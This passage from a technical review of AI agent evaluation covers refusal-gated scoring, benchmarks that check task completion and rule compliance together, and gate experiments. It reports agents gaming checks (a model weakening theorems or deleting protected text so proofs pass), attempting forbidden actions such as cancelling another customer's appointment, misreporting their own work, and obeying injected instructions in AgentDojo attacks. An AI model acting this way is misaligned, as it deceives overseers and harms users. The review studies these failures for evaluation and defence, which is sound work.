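The stereotyped share rose because of that steeper drop. Of the 1,631 questions the model answered at either stage, it answered only 564 at both, so the two percentages describe largely different questions. As a rough check, Han shuffled the labels of the models being compared. Shuffling alone produced gaps of 4.7 to 7.0 percentage points, about as large as the real one.

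Han also splits the change in stereotyped answers into two parts. If *A* is the share of questions answered and *L* is the stereotyped share of those answers, the overall rate is *S* = *A* × *L*. For any two models, labeled 0 and 1:

*S*₁ − *S*₀ = *L*₀(*A*₁ − *A*₀) + *A*₁(*L*₁ − *L*₀)

The first term is the effect of answering more or less often, and the second is the effect of a different mix of answers. Between the original model and the safety-trained one, the first term was −9.56 percentage points and the second was +0.45. The improvement therefore came entirely from answering less often, and the changed mix of answers slightly reduced it.

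Han warns against treating the second term as a measure of what the model prefers, and the worked example shows why. The same formula splits the gate's effect on the refusal-as-failure score into −8 points from lower coverage and +3 points from a higher success rate on answered requests. The +3 does not show an improvement in ability, because the gated model solved nothing that it had not solved before.

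### Worst-case bounds

An evaluator who cannot turn the gate off can still bound the gate-off score. In the worked example, the score would be 675/900 (75%) if the model would have failed all 90 blocked requests, and 765/900 (85%) if it would have solved them all. The true score of 80% lies within this range. The only assumption is that the gate does not alter the answers it lets through.

The range is always as wide as the share of missing answers, here 10 percentage points. Sending more requests of the same kind through the gate reduces sampling error but does not narrow the range.

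For DISCERN, the range is too wide to be very useful. Fable 5 scored 83.3 on the 63.3% of data-checking tasks that it answered. If every task counted equally, its score on all of them could be from about 53 to 89. The benchmark weights tasks somewhat unequally, so these limits are approximate. Seven of the eight ranked models score within this range, so we cannot tell from the data where Fable 5 would rank. On the hypothesis tasks, where it answered 2 of 22, the range is from about 7 to 98.

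By contrast, only 3.1% of calls failed to return a usable answer in *Following the Preference, Missing the Optimum* (2026), which examines housing recommendations from AI models. For one model, though, the failure rate varied from 2.4% to 4.7% depending on the identity cue in the prompt, so discarding the failures might have created or hidden a difference between groups. The worst-case range for one measured rate was 37.8% to 41.0%, around an observed 39.0%, so the missing answers could not have changed that rate much.

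Bounds are also useful when refusals affect a comparison instead of a single score. In *JudgeSense*, Bellibatlu, Raff and Zhang (2026) tested whether 25 language models that judge other models' output give the same verdict when the evaluator rewords the instruction. In one task, the judges chose which of two passages about COVID-19 was more relevant to a query. Claude Sonnet 4.5 refused 249 of 1,000 calls on this task, and another 168 of its responses had no readable verdict. Claude Haiku 4.5 refused none of the same prompts.

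A test program that counted refusals as unreadable responses would report that Sonnet ignored the answer format in 41.7% of calls. Among the calls Sonnet did not refuse, the rate was 22.4%. Bellibatlu and colleagues count an unreadable response as disagreement, because the judge completed a response, and they leave refusals out of the agreement score. They rejected treating "refused" as a third verdict because a judge that refused everything would then appear perfectly consistent.

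Leaving refusals out creates its own selection problem, because rewording an instruction can change whether the judge refuses. Bellibatlu and colleagues checked for this in two ways. First, they compared three Claude judges on the 187 of 250 items that all three had answered under both wordings, and the estimates barely changed. This comparison is fair for the shared items but doesn't cover the other 63. Second, they calculated worst-case bounds. Sonnet's agreement between wordings could be from 48.6% to 74.6%, because 130 of the 500 pairs were missing verdicts.

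Other corrections give narrower results by assuming more. In one experiment from *MIRROR* (2026), a benchmark of whether models know their own limits, technical failures removed 28% of the calls. The estimated reduction in a failure rate depended on how the analysis treated the gaps:

| Treatment of missing results | Estimated reduction |
|---|---|
| Leave them out | 72.9% |
| Count them as incorrect | 55.5% |
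| Reweight the remaining results to resemble the full set | 72.9% |
| Allow missing results to differ moderately from the rest | 12.3% to 77.8% |

Reweighting gave the same figure as leaving out the non-answers, but this is weak reassurance because reweighting corrects only for features the evaluator recorded, such as a question's subject and difficulty. *GYROval* (2026), a test of cultural values in language models, uses another common correction, which replaces each refusal with the most frequent response to the same item. This assumes the model would have given typical answers to the items it refused.

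Worst-case bounds also have to allow for sampling error. *Artificial Societies Benchmark* (2026) compares methods of predicting people's answers, and sets the error on each missing prediction first to 0 and then to 1. In 256 of 270 comparisons, the direction of the difference did not depend on the missing predictions. The direction was clear in only 102 once the analysis also allowed for sampling error.

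### Running the same items with the gate on and off

The direct remedy is to run every item under both conditions and record each pair of results. For the worked example, this gives:

| Request | Gate off | Gate on | Number |
|---|---|---|---|
| Permitted | Solved | Solved | 675 |
| Permitted | Solved | Blocked | 45 |
| Permitted | Not solved | Not solved | 135 |
| Permitted | Not solved | Blocked | 45 |
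| Forbidden | Answered | Answered | 6 |
| Forbidden | Answered | Blocked | 54 |
| Forbidden | Refused | Refused | 4 |
| Forbidden | Refused | Blocked | 36 |

Every score discussed so far, except the fallback score, can be calculated from these eight counts. The table also shows that, of the gate's 180 blocks, 54 prevented a violation, 45 prevented the model from solving a task, and 81 did neither. Those 81 still matter to users, because 45 of them were false blocks of permitted requests that the model would have gotten wrong.

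Unlike the models in this example, real models can solve a request on one attempt and fail it on the next, so some results will appear to change because of the gate when the cause is chance. Bellibatlu and colleagues measured this kind of noise by sending each judge the identical prompt twice. On the relevance task, Sonnet 4.5 gave the same judgment both times in only 78.9% of cases. An evaluator can likewise run the gate-off condition twice and check whether turning the gate on changes more results than repeating the test does.

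For a single question and answer, an evaluator can record the responses with the gate off and then work out which ones the gate would have stopped. Agents need two live runs, one with the gate on and one with it off, because Ray found that a block can change what an agent does next.

Outside evaluators often cannot switch off a company's safeguards. Huang and colleagues have applied to an Anthropic program that gives verified life-science organizations access under different safeguard settings. If Anthropic admits them, they plan to measure Fable 5's coverage and performance again and report the results separately. This would come closer to a paired test, although the model would still have safeguards.

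### Selective prediction and the risk–coverage curve

A large body of older work covers systems that are allowed to decline, under the names selective prediction, selective classification and classification with a reject option. El-Yaniv and Wiener (2010), in *On the Foundations of Noise-free Selective Classification*, trace it to papers that Chow published in 1957 and 1970. *Optimal Strategies for Reject Option Classifiers* describes Chow's approach as assigning one penalty to errors and another to abstaining, then minimizing the expected total. If the penalty is 1 for a wrong answer and 0.2 for abstaining, the system should answer only when its chance of being wrong is below 20%.

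El-Yaniv and Wiener define a selective classifier as a pair of functions (*f*, *g*). The classifier *f* predicts a label for an input *x*, and the selection function *g*(*x*) gives the probability of accepting the input instead of rejecting it. Two quantities describe how well the pair works:

- Coverage, in this notation, is the average of *g*(*x*) over all inputs.
- Selective risk is the average loss on the accepted inputs. When each error costs 1, it equals one minus the answered-only score.

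Risk and coverage usually trade off, so researchers plot one against the other as a risk–coverage curve. A system at full coverage has its ordinary error rate. As it declines more of the inputs it is least confident about, coverage falls, and risk also falls if its confidence is informative. *Selective Classification for Deep Neural Networks* (2017) describes a method that takes an acceptable risk from the user and searches for a selection function that meets it with high probability while keeping coverage as high as possible.

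The worked example shows how much the score depends on which requests go unanswered. In each case below, the system declines 90 of the 900 permitted requests, so coverage is 90%.

| The 90 declined requests | Answered-only score | Selective risk |
|---|---|---|
| All ones the model would fail | 88.9% | 11.1% |
| Half ones it would solve, as with the gate | 83.3% | 16.7% |
| Chosen at random | 80% on average | 20% on average |
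| All ones the model would solve | 77.8% | 22.2% |

The first row is the goal for a selective predictor. How close it comes is a fair test of whether it can detect when it is likely to be wrong.

El-Yaniv and Wiener also studied when a system can avoid errors altogether while still answering some inputs. They assume that the data contain no noise and that one of the candidate rules is exactly right. The best strategy is to keep every rule consistent with the training examples and answer only when all of them agree. If the number of candidate rules is finite, the share of rejected inputs shrinks roughly in inverse proportion to the number of training examples. If it is infinite, in some cases the system must reject every input.

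### Where policy blocks differ from doubt

El-Yaniv and Wiener note that most reject mechanisms rest on doubt: "when confused or when in doubt, refuse to classify". A policy block depends instead on the subject of the request. For example, a gate that blocks questions about dangerous viruses may block some that the model behind it could answer correctly. An evaluator therefore cannot assume that blocked requests are the hard ones, or that lower coverage will raise accuracy.

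DISCERN provides some evidence on whether Fable 5 refused tasks because of low confidence in its answers. Huang and colleagues estimated the difficulty of each data and analysis task by how badly the eight comparison models did on it, on a scale from 0 (all solved it perfectly) to 1 (none scored). The tasks Fable 5 refused averaged 0.309 and those it answered averaged 0.262, a difference that was not statistically significant (p = 0.47). Across five groups of tasks, from easiest to hardest, the refusal rates were 49%, 28%, 33%, 42% and 50%. If low confidence explained the refusals, the easiest group should have had the lowest rate, but its rate was nearly the highest.

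The refusals followed subject matter more closely than difficulty. Of 32 families of related tasks, Fable 5 refused 12 entirely and answered 16 entirely. It refused all ten data-checking tasks on proteins, which were among the easier ones, and answered all four tasks in a much harder family on links between predicted gene expression and disease. All eight comparison models had perfect scores on four of the tasks that Fable 5 refused. Huang and colleagues say this pattern is compatible with selective safeguards but does not identify the mechanism. They also note that a non-significant difference in difficulty does not make the missing tasks a random sample. Because whole families are missing, Fable 5's score on the tasks it answered cannot be treated as its score on the full benchmark.

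Abstaining and refusing also prevent different harms. In Chow's framework, the harm comes from wrong answers, so a more accurate system has less reason to abstain. But a correct answer to a forbidden request is the harmful one, so a model that is 99% sure how to make a nerve agent has more reason to refuse than one that would get it wrong. No confidence threshold can represent both harms, because greater confidence favors answering in one case and refusing in the other.

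The two kinds of refusal can nevertheless look alike to a reader, and they partly overlap inside the model. Son, Kim and colleagues (2026), in *A Unified Mechanistic Analysis of Knowledge- and Safety-Based Refusals*, built 213 sets of four closely matched prompts. Each set contained a question the model could not answer because it concerned something fictional or unsupported, a question it should not answer for safety or privacy reasons, and a harmless, answerable version of each. In six models, internal activity shifted in a similar direction for both kinds when the model went from answering to refusing. The peak cosine similarity between the two shifts was 0.70 to 0.79, where 1 means an identical direction.

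Safety refusals and refusals for lack of knowledge differed more clearly in the models' later layers. Son and colleagues also trained simple classifiers on the models' internal activity. A classifier trained to detect safety refusals recognized refusals for lack of knowledge with 80% to 86% accuracy. One trained on refusals for lack of knowledge recognized safety refusals with only 58% to 63% accuracy, compared with 50% for guessing. The two kinds of refusal thus share a general signal, but that signal alone does not identify the reason for refusing.

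Evaluators therefore need to record why each request went unanswered rather than infer the reason from the refusal's wording. *RefusalBench* (2025), for example, tests only refusals that stem from unreliable information and excludes those based on policy. For a system that refuses for both reasons, a risk–coverage curve is informative about the abstentions that come from doubt. Policy blocks should be counted separately, as false blocks and prevented violations, because plotting them on the same curve would make a strict gate look like a badly calibrated model.

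## Benchmarks that check the task and the rules on the same run

An evaluator who tests ability on one set of tasks and compliance on another can only put bounds on how often a system finishes a task without breaking a rule. Several recent benchmarks count these joint successes directly by checking both on the same run. After the agent attempts a task, a completion check tests whether it finished the task, and rule checks look for breaches in the record of the run, the final state or both. The run is a joint success only if it passes every check.

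The completion check has to be independent of the agent. *WebPageBench* (2026) verifies success from recorded events and compares it with the agent's own signal that it has finished. GPT-5.6 Luna, running in software called OpenManus, signaled completion on every task but succeeded on only 59%. Gemini, running in OpenHands, solved 57% of the tasks but signaled completion on only 46%.

### Completion under policy

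Levy, Wiesel and colleagues (2024), in *ST-WebAgentBench*, applied this design to agents that work in a web browser. Its 375 tasks take place in GitLab, which hosts software projects, in a shop's administration site, and in SuiteCRM, which holds customer records. The tasks carry 3,057 policy instances, about eight per task, in six categories:

- Under user consent, the agent must ask before an irreversible step, such as deleting a customer record.
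- Boundary rules keep it out of areas it has no business in, such as financial reports.
- Strict execution forbids unrequested actions and invented data.
- Hierarchy rules put company policy above the user's preferences, and those above the task's instructions. An agent must keep a new project private even if the user wants it public.
- Security rules cover sensitive data and hidden instructions planted in a web page.
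- Error handling requires the agent to report obstacles and ask for missing information.

The agents receive the active rules at every step, so a breach does not come from missing information about the rules.

Let *T* be the number of tasks. *C*(*t*) is 1 if the agent completes task *t* and 0 if it does not, *V*(*d*, *t*) is the number of violations in category *d* on that task, and *P*(*d*) is the number of policy instances in the category. The benchmark's main measures are:

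- completion rate = (1/*T*) × Σₜ *C*(*t*)
- completion under policy = (1/*T*) × Σₜ *C*(*t*) × **1**[Σ_d *V*(*d*, *t*) = 0]
- risk ratio for category *d* = Σₜ *V*(*d*, *t*) / *P*(*d*)

The symbol **1**[…] equals 1 when the condition in brackets holds and 0 otherwise, so completion under policy is the same measure as joint success. The risk ratio shows which kinds of rule an agent breaks, but its denominator includes rules that never came into play. Boundary rules are the largest category, with 1,120 instances, but the agents rarely triggered them. Levy and colleagues suspect that these rules apply late in long tasks, at stages the agents seldom reached. A low risk ratio for boundary rules is therefore weak evidence of compliance.

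They tested three publicly available agents, all running on GPT-4o:

| Agent | Completion | Completion under policy | Share of completions that broke a rule |
|---|---|---|---|
| AgentWorkflowMemory | 34% | 20% | 41% |
| WorkArena-Legacy | 26% | 15% | 42% |
| WebVoyager | 12.8% | 10.3% | 20% |
| Average | 24.3% | 15.0% | 38% |

About 70% of the violations concerned user consent or strict execution. WebVoyager, the least capable of the three agents, has the smallest gap between the two scores, but Levy and colleagues attribute this to the agent rarely reaching the pages where rules apply.

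The scoring behind these percentages is also lenient, because a task counts as a success if any of three attempts succeeds. When Levy and colleagues required the agent to finish the task and follow every rule in all three attempts, the scores fell to between 2% and 5%.

Completion under policy fell from 18.2% on tasks with one active policy to 7.1% on tasks with five or more, while plain completion hardly changed. Levy and colleagues conclude that agents lack robust ways of handling several constraints at once. But more rules also give an agent more chances to break one, which could explain the fall equally well. If plain completion is about 24.3% at every number of rules, roughly 75% of completions were compliant when there was one rule. An agent that kept each of five rules with that probability, independently, would keep all five 24% of the time, and its completion under policy would be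 about 6%. The observed 7.1% is slightly higher, so these figures are not evidence that the rules interfere with one another.

Web agents have improved a great deal since then. AgentWorkflowMemory scored 35.5% on WebArena, the benchmark ST-WebAgentBench is based on. On WebArena-Verified, a revised version, the *NorthCUA Technical Report* (2026) gives 71.3% for Claude Fable 5 and 73.9% for the strongest of its own models. These newer scores measure only completion, so they don't show whether the share of completions that break a rule has changed from 38%.

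### Prohibitions and the full contract

*CRM-Agent-Bench* provides more recent evidence on both scores. It tested sixteen systems, including Claude Opus 5 and GPT-5.6 Sol. The agents use software tools directly instead of clicking through web pages. Each task has its own contract, with checks drawn from six families: required actions, their arguments, their order, the content of the reply, the final state of the records, and prohibitions. A run succeeds only if it passes every check in the task's contract.

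One run shows why the benchmark needs several kinds of check. A customer asked Claude Sonnet 4.6 to process a $15.50 payment, and it did so correctly. When the customer pressed for more details, the agent wrongly said that it had made up its earlier report, and it later repeated the whole checkout. The checks on actions, order and reply all passed, but the run failed because the customer's loyalty balance was 310 points instead of 155.

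Of the 555 tasks, 165 contain a prohibition. With sixteen systems, this gives 2,640 runs:

| Result | Runs | Share |
|---|---|---|
| Passed the full contract | 1,764 | 66.8% |
| Broke no prohibition but failed another check | 644 | 24.4% |
| Broke a prohibition | 232 | 8.8% |

The agents passed every prohibition check in 91.2% of the runs but met the full contract in only 66.8%. In nearly three-quarters of the failures, the agent left out a required step, used a wrong argument or gave an inadequate reply, but did nothing forbidden.

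Nemotron Super 3 120B had the best record on prohibitions but ranked 14th overall and met the full contract on only 59.4% of these tasks. It made the fewest tool calls of any system, about two per task, and had the most failures from missing or incorrect actions. An agent that does less has fewer chances to do something forbidden, which may partly explain Nemotron's record on prohibitions.

Weaker systems are not reliably more compliant, however. The two systems tied for last place overall also had the lowest compliance, 84.8%. Differences near the top are small. Gemini 3.8 Flash, the overall leader, broke a prohibition on 13 tasks and Nemotron Super on 8. Each task was run only once, so chance could explain the order.

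### Why the two benchmarks point in different directions

The main problem appears to be agents that finish the task but break a rule on ST-WebAgentBench, and agents that keep the prohibitions but don't finish on CRM-Agent-Bench. Part of this contrast arises because joint success is compared with a different measure in each case. For ST-WebAgentBench, Levy and colleagues subtract it from completion, which isolates finished runs that broke a rule, while CRM-Agent-Bench subtracts it from compliance, which isolates compliant runs that failed some other requirement. Both kinds of run can occur in either benchmark.

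There is also a real difference between the results. Even if all 232 runs that broke a prohibition in CRM-Agent-Bench had met the rest of the contract, they would make up only 12% of completions (232 of 1,996), compared with 38% in ST-WebAgentBench. At least four features of the benchmarks could contribute to the difference.

The most important difference between the benchmarks is how they score a required step that the agent skips. ST-WebAgentBench counts a failure to ask for confirmation as a policy violation, while CRM-Agent-Bench counts a missing step as an incomplete task. In one CRM-Agent-Bench run, GPT-5.5 took a $40 card payment and a $60 PayPal payment, issued both receipts and awarded the right number of loyalty points, but made neither of the two required entries in the transaction log. The customer got everything they asked for, but the agent didn't follow the company's procedure.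 CRM-Agent-Bench classifies this run as "broke no prohibition, failed another check". An evaluator who treated logging as a policy would classify it as "completed the task, broke a rule".

The benchmarks also differ in the number of rules per task. ST-WebAgentBench has about eight policies per task, while the 165 constrained tasks in CRM-Agent-Bench average fewer than two prohibitions each (304 in total). The agents in CRM-Agent-Bench also run on much newer models.

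In CRM-Agent-Bench, the surrounding software gives the agent only the tools for the kind of request it is handling. The paper examines 2,176 runs on tasks that restrict particular tools or how an agent may use them. In 43% of these runs, none of the restricted tools was available at any point, so the agent could not have broken those rules.

### Leaving out the goal or the rules

*AM-Bench* (Huang, Li and colleagues, 2026) produced both patterns with the same agents and tasks by changing what the agents were told. It adapted 48 command-line and office tasks, such as setting directory permissions or transcribing audio. Each task has a complete version and six others in which the goal, the context or the rules are ambiguous or missing. Five models attempted every version three times in each of four harnesses, the programs that manage a model's context and tool use, for a total of 20,160 runs.

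The evaluators scored every version of a task against the complete one, including rules that the agent had not received. They measured completion, compliance and "success", which requires both:

| What the agent was told | Completion | Compliance | Both |
|---|---|---|---|
| Everything | 77.0% | 98.7% | 76.5% |
| Goal missing | 13.8% | 92.5% | 12.5% |
| Context missing | 21.0% | 91.9% | 19.4% |
| Rules ambiguous | 72.3% | 46.6% | 33.7% |
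| Rules missing | 77.5% | 4.7% | 0.0% |

The agents mostly kept the rules but achieved little when they had no goal. Without the rules, their completion rate rose slightly, from 77.0% to 77.5%, but every completed run broke at least one rule. An evaluator who tracked only completion would have missed these violations.

The 4.7% shows that these agents did not infer the limits themselves. It does not measure disobedience, because they had not been given the rules. The environments also deliberately contain restricted tools, some of which open protected files. In the permissions task, for example, an agent fails the compliance check if it reads a forbidden source of credentials, even if it sets every permission correctly. The 98.7% is encouraging about agents that receive clear rules, at least on tasks of this kind.

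The choice of score changes which system looks best. With ambiguous rules, DeepSeek V4 Flash had a completion rate 5.0 percentage points higher than GLM-5.3's, but its joint success rate was 12.7 points lower. Among the harnesses, Codex led NullClaw by 10.7 points on completion but trailed it by 5.4 points on joint success.

The ranking changes again when repeated attempts are counted. Averaged over the six incomplete versions, Codex succeeded in at least one of three attempts in 36.1% of cases, against 28.1% for NullClaw. But Codex succeeded in all three in only 9.7% of cases, against 12.1% for NullClaw. A company might therefore prefer Codex if it can check the output and try again, and NullClaw if it can't.

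In some of the unfinished runs, the agent stopped to ask a question. Huang and colleagues gave no replies, so an agent that sensibly asked what the goal was could not finish. To estimate the effect, they replaced the result of each such run with the same system's average result on the complete version of the task. Joint success rose from 12.5% to 36.6% when the goal was missing, but only from 0% to 3.2% when the rules were missing. Agents rarely asked about unclear or missing rules, so answering their questions would prevent few of these violations.

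### Attempts that the system rejects

Benchmarks of this design also have to decide whether a blocked attempt counts as a violation. In one CRM-Agent-Bench task, a user asks the agent to reschedule another customer's appointment and claims to have permission. The agent has a tool for canceling appointments, but the tool rejects the call because the user does not own the booking. Thirteen of the sixteen systems tried to cancel the appointment, some more than once, and only Claude Opus 5, Claude Sonnet 5 and Claude Haiku 4.5 did not try. All 19 calls failed, so no appointment changed, and the thirteen systems committed a violation only if blocked attempts count.

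*CRM-Agent-Bench* fails all thirteen, because its prohibitions cover attempts. Twelve of them still passed the check on the reply, so an evaluator who read only the conversation would have missed the attempts. This is a single task, but it suggests the 91.2% would be lower if more users asked outright for something forbidden and more agents had the tool to do it.

*AutoOntologyBench* (Shao, Xiao and colleagues, 2026) instead counts a forbidden change as a violation only if it takes effect. The benchmark tests whether agents can solve tasks by building an ontology, a structured description of the concepts in a field and how they relate. Some tasks involve changing the settings of a computer cluster under an admission policy, which accepts or rejects each change. A run scores *S* = 1 if it reaches the goal, and its valid success is *S* × **1**[ν = 0], where ν is the number of violations. The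 benchmark logs requests that the policy rejects but does not add them to ν. By this rule, the thirteen systems in the appointment task committed no violations.

Across nine models and 19,947 tasks, valid success stayed within 0.4 percentage points of ordinary success. This small gap does not show that the agents were compliant, because the two scores can differ only in the 2 of 16 task environments that have an admission policy, and the other 14 dilute any difference. In one test condition, the scores are always identical because the model returns a single answer and carries out no actions.

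An evaluator can get both counts from the same run. In another CRM-Agent-Bench experiment, GPT-5.5 attempted the appointment task and failed the check on forbidden calls, but passed the check that the protected record was unchanged.

### Accepted proofs with altered theorems

*CAPRI* (Woodcock, Leite and colleagues, 2026) uses unusually exact checks for both the task and the rules. The researchers asked GPT-5.6 Sol to repair broken proofs for Isabelle, a program that checks mathematical proofs. Isabelle certifies that the submitted file is logically sound, but not that it still contains the theorem the developer wanted proved. A model could weaken a hard theorem to make it easy to prove, and Isabelle would correctly accept the result.

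The contract for each repair marks the part of the file the model may edit. A separate checker compares the original files with the new ones and requires everything outside that part to be byte-for-byte identical. It also rejects certain commands, such as one that admits a theorem without proof. A repair counts only if Isabelle accepts it and it conforms to the contract.

Woodcock and colleagues tested five workflows on twelve failed proofs, three times each. Of the 180 runs, three produced no usable output. The others ended as follows:

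| | Kept to the contract | Broke the contract |
|---|---|---|
| Isabelle accepted the file | 138 valid successes | 6 false successes |
| Isabelle rejected the file | 31 safe failures | 2 rejected violations |

Six of the 144 accepted files had therefore altered protected text. In one, the model added the statement it was supposed to prove as an assumption, which made the proof trivial. In the other five, it deleted surrounding text that the contract protected. All six would have counted as successful repairs if Isabelle had been the only check.

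All six false successes came from the two workflows that let the model edit the whole file and try up to four times, where they made up 8.7% of the 69 accepted files. Woodcock and colleagues ended a run when a false success occurred, because a later valid repair would have hidden it. They also tested a workflow in which the model could return only the text of the proof. It produced no violations and 29 valid repairs in 36 runs, compared with 31 for the most similar workflow with full editing. Because the test used twelve proofs from the researchers' own projects, these rates are not estimates for proof repair in general.

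### Rules that nobody encoded

Woodcock and colleagues' contract forbids every change except those it allows, so it catches changes that nobody foresaw. But it also rejects harmless ones, such as tidying the layout of a neighboring line. Most contracts for agents instead list what is forbidden, so they miss any violation that isn't on the list.

CRM-Agent-Bench demonstrates this on its own benchmark by adding an unrequested $1 transfer between two accounts after a valid checkout. The run still passed, because the contract protected the customer's loyalty balance but not the two account balances. Only 45 of the 555 tasks protect any record from unwanted changes.

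They also asked an auditor, who did not know the benchmark's verdicts, to judge whether 16 runs were acceptable as business operations. The auditor agreed with the programmatic checks on 14 and, as expected, was stricter on the other two, rejecting runs that the checks had accepted. One was the $1 transfer. In the other, a payment tool recorded a third $55 payment after the user had asked only for a receipt. The researchers chose the 16 runs to probe weak points, so 2 in 16 is not an error rate.

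A benchmark can narrow this gap by comparing all records before and after a run and allowing only the expected changes. According to CRM-Agent-Bench, two other benchmarks, AppWorld and STATE-Bench, protect unrelated records more broadly in this way. The comparison still misses forbidden acts that don't change the records, such as reading a file or giving a customer misleading advice.

### Errors in the checkers

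Joint success also depends on whether each check is accurate. A run has to pass all of them, so one overly strict check is enough to fail a good run. ST-WebAgentBench checks whether an agent asked for consent by measuring how closely its message resembles a template, so an agent that asks properly but in unusual words could fail.

In CRM-Agent-Bench, a language model judges the replies. Human raters assessed 108 of its verdicts, two raters for each. The raters agreed on 96, and the judge matched them on 92 of those. In the other four, the judge failed a reply that both raters had passed. The sample contained more failures than usual, so these figures do not measure the judge's accuracy on the full benchmark.

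Another language model plays the customer, and its behavior adds noise. Replacing it with a different model changed between 6.6% and 13.5% of the verdicts, depending on the agent. Much of this is ordinary run-to-run variation, since repeating the runs with the same simulated customer changed between 4.9% and 9.6%. Average scores moved by no more than two percentage points, so they are more reliable than the verdict on any one run.

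Evaluators can test a checker before relying on it by giving it cases with known answers. Woodcock and colleagues confirmed that theirs accepted a correct repair and rejected one that replaced the theorem with the trivial statement "True", though the checker has not been formally proved correct. Shao and colleagues ran similar tests on every task before adding it to their benchmark. Where the test applied, the checker had to accept a reference answer and reject a wrong one. They excluded 53 of 20,000 candidate tasks, 35 of them because the stated goal did not match what the checker measured.

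### Workflows in which every step complies

A run can also break a rule although each of its steps is permitted. Kurady, Grandhi and colleagues (2026), in *Compositional Policy Violations*, give the example of a purchasing agent that may spend up to $100 per purchase and $250 per day. It makes three purchases of $90. Each is within the limit, but the total of $270 is not. They call this a cumulative sum violation and describe three other types, with examples from commercial insurance:

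- In threshold laundering, a check comes too early. An account with $210,000 in past losses passes a $250,000 limit. A later document adds a $75,000 claim, and nobody repeats the check.
- In authority creep, several steps each make a defensible judgment that removes a reason for review. A file arrives with four irregularities, and three would require a senior decision. Successive steps explain away three of them, so the file that reaches the final check has only one.
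- In context collapse, each step summarizes the previous summary faithfully, but the losses add up. Of five facts that supported sending a case for further review, the person who approves it sees one.

The paper reports no experiment, so it does not show how common these violations are. Its central claim, that no improvement in step-by-step checks can detect them, holds for checks that examine one step at a time. A gate with memory, like the one for Ray's daily transfer cap, would stop the third purchase. Repeating the loss check just before the insurer issues a quote would also catch the $285,000 account.

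Benchmarks that examine the whole run can also detect a cumulative violation if someone has encoded a rule for the total. If the contract contains only the $100 limit, all three purchases pass and the run counts as a joint success. Authority creep and context collapse are harder to test for because the evaluator has to check the original file and judge what the decision should have been.

Kurady and colleagues point out that even a check of the whole record has limits. If a step deletes evidence as unimportant, nobody can reconstruct the original count. If one customer appears under two names, the totals will be wrong. And if the evaluator uses a language model to judge whether an irregularity was serious, that model may have the same bias as the model that dismissed it.

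## Experiments that add a gate or rewrite outputs

Benchmarks can show how often agents break rules, but not how much a gate would help. To find out, researchers run the same tasks on the same model with the gate on and with it off. In each condition, an evaluator needs to log at least five things:

- attempted violations
- blocks
- committed violations
- false blocks
- recoveries, which are runs that complete the task after a block

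*Formal Policy Enforcement for Agentic Systems* (Palumbo, Choudhary and colleagues, 2026) tests a gate called FORGE, which checks each tool call against formal rules and the history of the run. In one experiment, a team of agents assessed whether a class of drugs affects a health outcome. The agents needed approval before querying the US drug-label database. Without the gate, they made 40 unapproved queries over 15 runs and broke the rule in every run. With the gate, FORGE blocked 40 queries, and none got through without approval. The agents followed the instructions in its error message to get approval, then tried again.

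All 15 runs gave the correct answer with and without the gate, so utility stayed at 100%. Compliance rose from 0% without the gate to 100% with it. The average cost of a run also rose, from 5.9 to 7.1 cents, partly because of the extra steps after each block.

The model should receive the same written rules with and without the gate. Otherwise, the comparison mixes the effect of the gate with the effect of telling the model the rules, which can be large and hard to predict. In *SOCpilot*, Barbieri, Meneses and colleagues (2026) asked two models to draft response plans for 200 real security incidents at a financial-sector organization. Adding the rules to the prompt lowered the share of plans that broke a rule from 54% to 47% for GPT-5.2, but raised it from 36% to 87% for Claude Sonnet 4.6. The paper does not identify the cause.

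### Utility and attack success in AgentDojo

Palumbo and colleagues also tested FORGE on AgentDojo, whose 97 tasks cover banking, Slack, travel and office work. In an attacked run, something the agent reads during the task contains an attacker's instructions, for example to send money to another account. The benchmark reports three scores:

- Benign utility is the share of tasks that the agent completes when there is no attack.
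- Utility under attack is the share of attacked runs in which the agent completes the user's task.
- Attack success is the share of attacked runs in which the attacker's goal is achieved.

An agent that pays the user's bill and also sends money to the attacker can count toward both utility under attack and attack success, so utility under attack doesn't measure how often agents complete the user's task while resisting the attack.

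Palumbo and colleagues compared two policies, both enforced by FORGE. The information-flow policy, taken from an earlier system called FIDES, forbids consequential actions once the agent has untrusted content in its context, and it forbids sending confidential information to unauthorized recipients. The provenance policy restricts actions based on where each detail came from. If the user named the recipient of a payment, the agent may still pay them after reading an untrusted email, but it may not pay an account that appears only in that email.

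They also tested a simpler defense, in which a language model chooses the tools for each task in advance. The agent ran on GPT-4o, a model from 2024, so the absolute scores are dated, but every configuration used the same model. In all four configurations below, the software repeated the user's request after each batch of tool results, which alone makes attacks less successful.

| Configuration | Benign utility | Utility under attack | Attack success, as AgentDojo scores it | Attack success, excluding blocked attempts |
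|---|---|---|---|---|
| No gate | 83.7% | 72.5% | 14.1% | 14.1% |
| Tools chosen in advance | 73.4% | 69.5% | 3.1% | 3.1% |
| FORGE, information-flow policy | 33.2% | 34.4% | 0.6% | 0.3% |
| FORGE, provenance policy | 62.5% | 63.8% | 0.9% | 0.2% |

Both FORGE policies stopped nearly all attacks, but the provenance policy kept almost twice as much benign utility as the other, a difference that a security score alone would not have shown. The provenance policy still lowered benign utility by 21 percentage points compared with no gate. Choosing tools in advance lowered it by only 10 points but let more attacks through.

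The gate lowered utility under attack by 8.7 points, but it could have raised joint success, which is the share of attacked runs that completed the task without a successful attack. The published averages only give bounds on this share. Without a gate, it was between 58.4% and 72.5%. With the provenance policy, it was between 63.6% and 63.8%, if blocked attempts do not count as successful attacks. The records of individual runs would show whether joint success rose or fell.

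Both FORGE policies have slightly higher utility under attack than benign utility, but this doesn't mean that attacks help the agent, because the two scores average over different mixes of tasks. *TraceGrant* (Liao, Wang and colleagues, 2026), which tested another gate on AgentDojo, reports that office tasks make up 40 of the 97 benign tasks but 560 of the 949 attacked cases.

The last two columns of the table differ because of one Slack attack. AgentDojo counts this attack as successful if the agent attempts the attacker's actions, even if a gate stops them. Under the provenance policy, 33 runs counted as successful attacks for this reason, although FORGE had refused all 110 of the attacker's calls. Excluding them leaves 10 successes in 4,745 attacked runs. In all 10, the agent's final reply named a hotel that the attacker wanted it to recommend. FORGE checks tool calls but not the final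 reply, so it could not have stopped these.

### Recovery after a block

After a block, an agent can give up, repeat the same action, look for a permitted route or try something else that is forbidden. How often it finds a permitted route largely determines what the gate costs in utility. Let *b* be the share of runs with at least one block, *u* the success rate in runs without a block, and *r* the success rate in runs with one. Then:

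utility = (1 − *b*) × *u* + *b* × *r*

Palumbo and colleagues ran the 97 benign tasks five times, for 485 runs under each policy. Their counts give the following values, with *u* worked out from the totals:

| Policy | Runs with a block (*b*) | Success without a block (*u*) | Success after a block (*r*) | Benign utility |
|---|---|---|---|---|
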